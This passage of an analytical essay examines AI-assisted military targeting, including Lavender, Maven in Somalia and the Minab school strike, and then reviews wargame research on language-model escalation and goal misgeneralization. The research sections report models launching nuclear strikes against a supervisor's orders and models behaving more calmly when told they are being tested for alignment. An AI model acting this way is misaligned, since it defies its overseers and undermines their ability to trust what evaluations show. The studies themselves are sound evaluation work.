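Much more of the story about Lavender is disputed. According to Airwars, the system at one point listed 37,000 people as possible targets because they seemed connected to Hamas. An unnamed Israeli intelligence source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

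The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify people as militants. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says that analysts examine each target independently. Both sides accept that software helped to organise information about suspected fighters. They disagree about whether listing someone in it came close to deciding to attack them, and about how carefully anyone checked. Outsiders can't resolve these disagreements because the sources were anonymous and Israel has not published its records. There is also no reliable count of the civilians who died because of either system.

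### More strikes can mean more mistakes

Suppose an army makes *N* strikes and a share *e* of them hit the wrong target. The number of wrongful strikes is then:

*W* = *N*·*e*

An army that makes 100 strikes with an error rate of 10% hits the wrong target ten times. If AI halves the error rate to 5% but lets the army make 1,000 strikes, the army hits the wrong target 50 times. To keep the number at ten, the error rate would have to fall to 1%. In general, an army that strikes *x* times as often has to divide its error rate by *x* to do no more harm than before.

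Increases of this size do happen. By Scott Sullivan's figures, Israel went from finding 50 targets a year to finding 100 a day, a rate more than 700 times as high. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, American-led forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the number of American strikes at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them. An error rate of just 1% across those 13,500 strikes would mean 135 mistaken strikes.

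The extra targets may also be less certain. An army that can strike only 100 targets will presumably choose those it is surest about, and to strike 1,000 it has to include others it is less sure about. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

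The calculation doesn't prove that faster targeting kills more civilians overall. Precise strikes might replace artillery fire that would have killed more people, or they might shorten the war. But the war in Iran was still going on nine months later, despite the speed of the opening attack.

Wrongful strikes are also only part of the harm, because civilians die in attacks on real military targets too. International law allows such an attack unless the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality. As Sullivan points out, it applies to each strike separately. If *hᵢ* is the number of civilians whom strike *i* is expected to kill, a commander has to compare *h*₁ with the advantage of the first strike, *h*₂ with the advantage of the second, and so on. The rule sets no limit on the sum:

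*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

A thousand strikes, each expected to kill one civilian, would together kill about a thousand civilians, and every strike could be lawful.

The rule offers some protection as an army moves down its target list. Killing a junior fighter brings less military advantage than killing a senior commander, so it justifies less civilian harm. But someone has to judge the military value of each target, which is hard to do in 20 seconds.

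### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept published with Airwars on 18 November, is the best-known attempt to measure what happened to civilians when Maven arrived. It compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia from the two years before American forces introduced Maven there, in December 2017, with those from the two years after. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis, and the last row follows from them.

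| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for roughly 19. The rise in deaths per strike is the opposite of what supporters of AI targeting would expect.

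This does not show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened rules that had required American forces to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without AI. They could also have hidden an improvement if Maven made strikes safer while the looser rules made them more dangerous. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that nobody can establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

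The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several armed forces operate in Somalia and that Airwars may attribute some of their strikes to the United States. A broad definition includes covert American strikes but may also include other countries' attacks.

Bot Mutiny reports that the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%, though these figures are not specific to Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the higher-profile wars. The journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed Carroll for a book on Maven, writes that mistakes there carried lower operational risks. If so, the military tried out an unreliable system where mistakes posed the least risk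 to its operations, as the second position would predict.

### The school in Minab

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in the south. Saturday is the first day of the Iranian school week, and the building was full of young children. The intended target was apparently a naval base next to the school.

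Reported death tolls range from 150 to at least 175. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* gives 165, and *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives more than 170, and Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) gives at least 175. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

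The school building had once been part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, three public entrances were opened and the watchtowers nearby were removed. Satellite pictures reviewed by The New York Times (2026) also show a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the American military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there reportedly turned the data into coordinates without checking current pictures, according to the legal website Just Security, which adds that the school had been visible online for years.

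Erfan reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The correction therefore never reached the officers who planned the strike almost seven years later.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. Semafor's sources blame people. Someone would have had to compare new satellite photographs with old ones to see the changes, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that. The Arms Control Association says it is unclear whether AI played a role, but also says the school was on an AI-generated target list. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that relying too much on AI was one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. They said Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated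 intelligence, which it did not do.

These accounts are compatible. The false label was years old and came from a human institution, so the software probably didn't mistake a school for a barracks. AI seems to have contributed the pace, and perhaps a false sense that something was checking the data. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether officers with more time would have looked at a current photograph. Crootof points to American strikes on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, before Maven existed, and on misidentified people in 2021 as earlier preventable mistakes.

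A targeting process that mistakenly included one school in a list of 1,000 targets would have an error rate of 0.1%, but could still kill more than 150 people in a morning. The real error rate was probably higher, because the Associated Press found that other targets struck that day also had civilian features visible from the air.

An enemy can benefit from outdated targeting data, which gives a military some reason to keep its records current. If Iran had moved its forces out of a listed building and left it empty, the Americans would have wasted a missile on it. This reason is strongest for targets that move, such as missile launchers. It is weaker for buildings, because a strike on a listed building looks successful from a distance even if its use has changed.

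Iran gained from the deaths in another way. Its state media released video of the strike and photographs of Tomahawk parts, according to NPR reporting carried by Michigan Public (2026). Erfan reports that Palantir later added features to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people missed. Palantir hasn't said that public anger led to the change. But the change followed a scandal and an investigation rather than any Iranian attack on the software, so it is better evidence for the effect of outside pressure than for that of adversarial pressure.

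The official investigation has moved slowly. President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible, although some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was. By mid-March a preliminary assessment had found that an American missile hit the school, and the Pentagon had begun a formal investigation. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In mid-October, Bloomberg said the Pentagon's report had been almost complete for months, but that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (cited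 in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

### The American programme to reduce civilian harm

Before the war, Central Command had a ten-person team for reducing civilian harm. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said only one person was left, according to The Intercept (2026). Erfan reports that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

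One American statute requires a senior Pentagon official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. A second requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which collects lessons from past incidents and advises commanders. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by the end of September 2025. The actions included training people to challenge the identification of targets, studying where civilians live and work, and building a database of incidents.

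In May 2026 the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), reported that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven of them (six according to an appendix) and partly completed the others. It had opened the centre, hired staff and rewritten military doctrine.

The programme already had serious problems by then. Officials in 14 parts of the department told the inspector general's staff that they had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The committee in charge took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions, and an official called the data on progress incomplete and inaccurate. Users who tested the database found it unusable. The Joint Staff, which supports the most senior American officers, had not set a common standard for how sure commanders must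 be that they have identified a target. In 2024 the department rejected congressional auditors' recommendation to set measures of whether the plan was working, so it would have been hard to tell whether even a completed plan protected civilians.

In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed abolishing or greatly reducing the centre. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the policy behind it. As of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the programme had largely stopped. The Army ended funding for the database, the committee no longer met, and many of the staff left or took other jobs. One command had largely shut down its work by March 2025.

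The Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says the centre lost about two-thirds of its staff. But the report's staffing figures, about 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of September, suggest a cut of more than three-quarters.

Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that the cuts would hurt the military too, by raising the risk of failed strikes, damaged alliances, more local resistance and longer wars. Misidentifying targets also wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties. Many of these officials evidently believed that harming civilians also harms the army responsible, as research on Iraq and Vietnam suggests, but this did not prevent the cuts.

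The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the two statutes. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said none was needed. He argued that the department was obeying the law because it had appointed the required official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the official must also oversee the policy and that the centre has specific tasks to perform. The Joint Staff disputed several findings, including the criticism of the committee, but the inspector general said the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence. Colby expected a review of the policy to finish by the end of 2026.

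This counts against the view that law fills the gap. Both statutes were still in force, but a department could keep nine people in an office and say it was complying. The cuts also don't show the effect of enemy pressure, since most came months before the war with Iran. But they left the military with far fewer people to check for civilians near targets when it entered that war, even though it could now choose targets much faster.

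### The case that AI targeting reduces harm

Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The argument has some force, because people also make terrible mistakes without AI. In Minab, the evidence that would have saved the school was in satellite pictures that someone needed to compare. Software can compare such pictures for every target on a list without getting tired, if somebody tells it to and acts on the result.

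The Center of Excellence had started to build such tools. It added a layer of information about civilians to the maps in the Maven Smart System, so officers planning strikes could see it on the same screen as their targets. It also developed an AI assistant to help staff analyse this information. In a 2025 exercise by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a trial version cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. Three other corps asked for access to improved versions.

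This is encouraging, but it measures only time saved in an exercise. The centre hasn't published evidence that the tool prevented any deaths, or that the faster checks were as accurate as the slow ones. Staff could use the saved time to examine each target more carefully or to approve more targets. The first day in Iran suggests that a military under orders to attack on a large scale will approve more targets. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that targeting may now move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

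Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures can't show whether it did, or whether it caused any deaths. The Pentagon could test whether AI makes strikes safer or more accurate by recording which strikes used it and comparing them with similar strikes that didn't. It would also have to publish the number of strikes, because more strikes could kill more civilians overall even if each one were safer.

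## Whether rivalry corrects or rewards a tendency to escalate

The pressure to approve more targets in less time could also lead two countries into a war that neither wanted. An army would itself suffer in such a war, so it has a reason to fix any system that tends to escalate. But it may also have a reason to keep it, since a country that looks ready to fight can sometimes get its way without fighting.

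### How AI could widen a conflict

AI could leave leaders too little time to think. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). If both sides' systems propose strikes within minutes, each government may cut its discussions short for fear that the other will act first. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that speed and a lack of emotion can become weaknesses in a crisis, when leaders often need to slow down and see the situation from the opponent's side.

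Armies also send signals through their actions, and an AI system can misinterpret those signals. If a system returns fire after a warning shot, the other side has to guess whether a commander ordered it or the system made a mistake. If the other side mistakes an error for an order, it retaliates for an attack that nobody intended.

Leaders may escalate because of the advice they get, even if they make every decision themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that officials with too much information to absorb could come to follow an AI adviser's proposals with little thought. If the adviser mostly proposed strikes, those officials would then be more likely to use force.

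Two systems can also react to each other. Suppose one army's system answers each attack with *f*₁ times as much force, and its rival's answers with *f*₂ times as much. Each full exchange then multiplies the violence by:

*f*₁·*f*₂

If both factors are 1.2, each exchange multiplies the violence by 1.44, and five exchanges make it about six times as great. If one factor is 1.2 and the other 0.8, the product is 0.96, and the fighting slowly dies down. An army that tests its system only against a calm opponent may therefore see every incident fade, and discover the danger only when it meets a rival whose system reacts as strongly as its own.

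### A game of Chicken

Game theorists use the game of Chicken to study crises in which each side wants the other to back down. It is named after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table gives the payoffs for one version, with the army's payoff first.

| | Rival yields | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Army yields** | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| **Army stands firm** | 2, −2 | −10, −10 |

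Let *p* be the chance that the rival stands firm. On average, the army gets:

- By standing firm: 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p*
- By yielding: −2*p*

Standing firm is better when 2 − 12*p* is greater than −2*p*, that is, when *p* is less than 0.2. An army therefore does better to stand firm against a rival that stands firm less than 20% of the time, and to yield to one that does so more often.

If both sides stand firm 20% of the time, 4% of crises end in disaster. Over 50 independent crises, the chance of at least one disaster is about 87%. Each side can expect to win about eight of the 50, but its average payoff is −0.4 per crisis, so both would do better if they always yielded.

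If armies keep the systems that do well and replace the others, behaviour moves towards standing firm 20% of the time. When rivals stand firm less often than that, the more aggressive systems do better and spread. When rivals stand firm more often, the aggressive systems run into disasters and armies drop them. Rivalry therefore corrects a system that escalates at every opportunity, but it also eliminates one that always backs down.

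Armies may not learn this much, because disasters are rare and records are short. Against a rival that stands firm 30% of the time, always standing firm does worse on average than yielding, with a payoff of −1.6 compared with −0.6. Yet about a third of the armies that always stood firm would win their first three crises, and they could easily conclude that the policy worked.

An army can also gain by giving up the ability to yield. If it hands the decision to a machine that never backs down, and the rival knows this, the rival's best response is to yield and lose 2 instead of 10. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people then have less control. This finding counts against the argument that commanders will insist on control. If both sides automate their threats this way, neither can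 yield in the next crisis, and it ends in disaster.

### Shared danger and deliberate provocation

Both sides have a strong interest in avoiding the worst outcome, and the payoffs show how much this matters. If a disaster costs each side *D* instead of 10, standing firm pays only while the rival does so less often than:

2/*D*

With *D* at 100, the limit falls from 20% to 2%. If both sides stand firm that often, the chance of disaster over 50 crises is only about 2%. Fear of a nuclear war could therefore keep both sides careful, if the people who design and choose the systems take the full loss into account. They may be less careful with patrol drones, because a skirmish between drones seems minor until it grows.

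Rivals that expect to meet again have another reason for restraint. Suppose both have been yielding, and one stands firm to gain 2. If both then go back to standing firm 20% of the time, each loses an average of 0.4 per crisis. After five more crises, these losses cancel the gain. An army that expects many more crises should therefore hold back, as the rival companies do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But this works only if each side can tell a deliberate move from an accident. A hotline may help by letting one side explain an accident, if the rival believes the explanation.

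Sometimes an enemy wants the army to overreact, for example to draw a neighbouring country into the war. The enemy can then exploit the tendency to escalate as it would any other weakness. After one such incident, the army has a strong reason to make its drones harder to provoke.

The same enemy may exploit restraint. If drones ignore small attacks, it can use them to take one village after another. So enemy pressure can push a system toward escalation or restraint, depending on what the enemy wants. The best fix is a system that can distinguish a probe from a real attack, but an army that can't build one has to choose whether to risk overreacting or underreacting. In a war over territory, it may well choose to risk overreacting.

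### The first language-model wargames

Most of the experimental evidence on AI and escalation comes from tests of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers have had these models play wargames, in which players act as leaders or commanders in an invented conflict, to see how far the models escalate.

In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues had copies of one language model play eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some games started with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

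All five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. The policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that GPT-4-Base was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers like the ones rated highly. This suggests that such training can restrain a model, though one model without it is weak evidence.

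These models are now several generations old, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in 12 newer ones, including Claude 3.5 and o1. Some of the newer models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the danger.

It is hard to say whether such behaviour is unusually aggressive without human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams through a crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first set the rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second move, they had to respond after it misfired and killed Chinese crew members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of experts in the same game.

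Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to use the AI weapon for targeting more often than people did, but all three models also chose more often to hold fire until fired upon. Payne later summarised the study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues say only that models can be, and they found no clear pattern in the second move.

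Some of their other results are more worrying. The researchers gave the players three priorities from the president: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. With these in its instructions, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because it treated the first two as reasons to shoot. The models also behaved the same whether the researchers described every team member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. An army therefore couldn't have relied on these models to predict how a particular enemy leadership would act, or made them cautious by giving them cautious characters.

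The game had no nuclear option. Lamparth and colleagues mention that when the American military first replaced human players with computer models in wargames, play became more "rational" but the use of nuclear weapons became more common.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other in longer games. The models led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

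Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intended action. They then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, from an escalation ladder. This was a list of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Neither model received the other's choice until both had chosen. The models received descriptions of the actions but not Payne's scores for them, which ranged from −95 to 1,000.

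Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even just a warning, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the escalation ladder. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident moved it three steps up the ladder to an attack on cities. The same accident would have done far less harm if the model had only been moving nuclear weapons forward as a warning.

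No model chose any of the escalation ladder's eight options for giving ground, even the purely symbolic gestures. The most conciliatory action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats rarely worked, as the opponent backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions.

The win rates are the most relevant evidence on whether rivalry rewards escalation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models. Its opponents learned that it would not retaliate and took advantage. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. Its typical peak on Payne's scale rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900, close to the top.

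GPT-5.2 also played one game against itself. It lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond talking about nuclear weapons, although one slowly lost territory. This fits the game of Chicken, in which two restrained players avoid disaster but a restrained player loses to an aggressive one. An army choosing between these models by their results in open-ended games would have picked Claude, which won all six of its games against the others. Across all its games, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons 86% of the time, though it never started an all-out war.

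The rules explain much of this. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Players were also told that backing down would drive away allies or embolden rivals, and in one scenario that whoever struck first would probably survive. Two games ended at the deadline with nuclear strikes that won them. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but only a simultaneous all-out attack counted as mutual destruction. Payne's game therefore offered a reward for standing firm in almost every turn and rarely imposed the full consequences of a disaster. It shows that these models could work out what the rules rewarded and would use nuclear weapons to get it, but it can't show that they would do the same if disaster had realistic consequences in the game.

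There were also only 21 games and no human players, and developers have since released successors to all three models.

### Asking one question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI advice on nuclear crises. (Its lead author is not the Jensen who modelled racing developers.) Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added that the country's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. They gave each version to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

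In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that picked a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

That seems to conflict with tactical nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games, especially as GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made more than 30 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would contain one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules and from how each side responded to the other. In the benchmark,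 a model gave one piece of advice and nothing happened afterwards. A test with single questions could therefore miss escalation that builds over a long crisis.

The benchmark's most useful finding may be how often models changed their answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. An adviser that recommends a nuclear threat one time and negotiations the next, on the same facts, is dangerous even if its advice is moderate on average. But a consistent model isn't necessarily a cautious one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, and it chose both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model.

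Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have chosen nuclear options more or less often.

Small changes in the instructions can matter just as much. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that their leaders expected them to win a contest in which only their side had nuclear weapons. The opponent could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. In one version, the model's side was certain to win without launching, but five models still launched in most of their runs, and GPT-5.2 launched in every English run.

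Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs of this version but in none of the Japanese ones. When the researcher told it to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs. That fell to 37% when the prompt stayed in English but the researcher told it to reason in Japanese. In Japanese, it often raised moral objections to killing, although the prompt didn't mention morality. Touchent suggests this may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on victims. Two allies could therefore buy the same model and get different advice because their staffs speak different languages.

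### How easily escalation can be reduced

Elbaum and Panter think much of the alarm is premature, because users can reduce escalation with simple changes that need no technical skill. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' 2024 wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times per variant. They chose it partly because its developers had given it little safety training, which should have made it harder to restrain.

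Lowering the model's temperature setting from 1 to nearly 0, which makes its output less random, reduced the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to write private notes about de-escalation before choosing its actions reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

So an army that wanted a less escalatory adviser could probably get one easily, at least for a system like this. But Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their aims. A player in Chicken can always reduce the risk of disaster by yielding more often, so a commander would want to know how much the calmer advice conceded. If the staff decided during a crisis that the advice was too timid, they could just as easily delete the sentence about de-escalation or ask for bolder options.

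Tests of these changes may overstate how well they work. Many models show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise when they may be in a test, and this can change how they behave. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. Half the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", which cut the models' average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. All 20 models became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

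The sentence also changed what the models responded to. Without it, the chance of success affected the answers of 17 of the 20 models most. With it, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they clearly gave more to civilians. Chupilkin's sentence was unusually blunt, and the experiment doesn't show that any model was trying to deceive. But an army that tested an AI adviser with questions about ethics could see calmer behavior than its officers would get in a real crisis.

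### What this says about systems in use

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that these games provide data about language models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. Models have less writing to learn from about how to end a nuclear crisis or accept a defeat. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies that train the models can check it against the training data.

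Their criticism matters less here, because the question is how the models behave. The larger problem is that armies don't use these models this way. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear decisions. A language model is more likely to summarise intelligence or draft options for a staff officer, configured with its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the basic model and needs its own tests. The experiments also provide little evidence about the software that steers drones or detects missiles, which mostly works in other ways. The main dangers for those systems are speed and misread signals, which a text-based wargame hardly tests.

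These studies show that escalation is a realistic failure for AI advisers, though not that the systems now in use are likely to start wars. They also show that escalation depends heavily on details that a buyer might not think to check.

All of these experiments tested general-purpose models, not systems that an army had bought and set up. Armies may test such systems in secret, so published research can't show how common these tests are. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon tried out five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023, but describe this as a test of planning ability. The American directive on autonomous weapons wouldn't require escalation tests for software that only gave advice. Fujimoto and Benz say that present safety methods can't guarantee reliable behaviour from advanced models once interactions between rival nations are involved.

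Testing would be cheap compared with testing a missile. If a system recommends a disastrous attack in one crisis out of 1,000, then 100 simulated crises will miss the fault about 90% of the time. An army would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, far fewer than the number of answers in the nuclear benchmark. Simulating the opponent is harder, because whether a crisis grows depends on both sides' systems and the army doesn't have its rival's. It can only use stand-ins, including some much more aggressive than the rival it expects.

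### Training a system to win

An army could go further and train a system on wargames, rewarding it for winning. None of these studies did that, so the best guides are the game of Chicken and the results from models without such training. Payne's win rates suggest that his games would have rewarded escalation. Touchent's results suggest that telling some models to win is enough to make them launch a pointless nuclear attack.

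How often the system learned to stand firm would depend on the game's penalty for a disaster. Suppose the designers set the penalty at 4 when 10 would match the real harm. In training, standing firm would then score better than yielding as long as the opponent stood firm less than half the time, and systems that trained against each other would end up standing firm about half the time. If two rivals both fielded such systems, both would stand firm in about a quarter of their crises, causing a disaster each time. If the designers set the penalty at 1, less than the penalty for yielding, the system would learn never to yield.

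These mistakes would be easy to make. Designers can count captured territory in a simulation, but they have to guess how much harm a nuclear war would do, and a game that ends as soon as one side launches leaves out the aftermath. The army could avoid these mistakes by penalizing disasters in full, and the system would then stand firm only 20% of the time. But against a system that stood firm 50% of the time, it would win 10% of the crises and its opponent 40%, so officials who compared the two by their wins would mistakenly buy the opponent.

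## Whether combat and adversarial testing reveal a wrongly learned goal

If a wargame's penalty for disaster is too small, a system trained on it learns what its designers rewarded, and they can find the mistake by rereading the rules of the game. Goal misgeneralization is harder to find because the reward is correct and the system earns it, but for the wrong reason. People who expect war to make AI safe think combat will eventually reveal the wrong goal, or that the army's own testers will reveal it by attacking the system as an enemy would.

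### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of a wrongly learned goal comes from a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and lava, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in random places. The agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin, because it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

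Counting coins would not have shown this clearly. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study named after the game, trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. The agent picked up coins that happened to lie in its path and moved past the others, but someone who saw only that number might think it was aiming for the coin and often failing. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

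A drone that seeks any roadside vehicle would also destroy many enemy trucks, since enemy trucks use roads. The army would have to estimate how many trucks such a drone would hit before it could infer anything about a drone's goal from the number of trucks destroyed.

The agent in the 2023 study trained on 100,000 different levels but still learned the wrong goal, because the coin was always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents and found that the more often the training levels placed the coin at random, the less often an agent learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

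This result gives some support to the view that an able enemy makes AI safe. A fairly small amount of the right variety corrected the goal, and the correction held in places where the agent had never seen a coin. But the researchers already knew which feature to vary. They also trained new agents on the varied levels instead of repairing the old one, and an army at war will often want to patch the system it has.

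### What an enemy adds to the evidence

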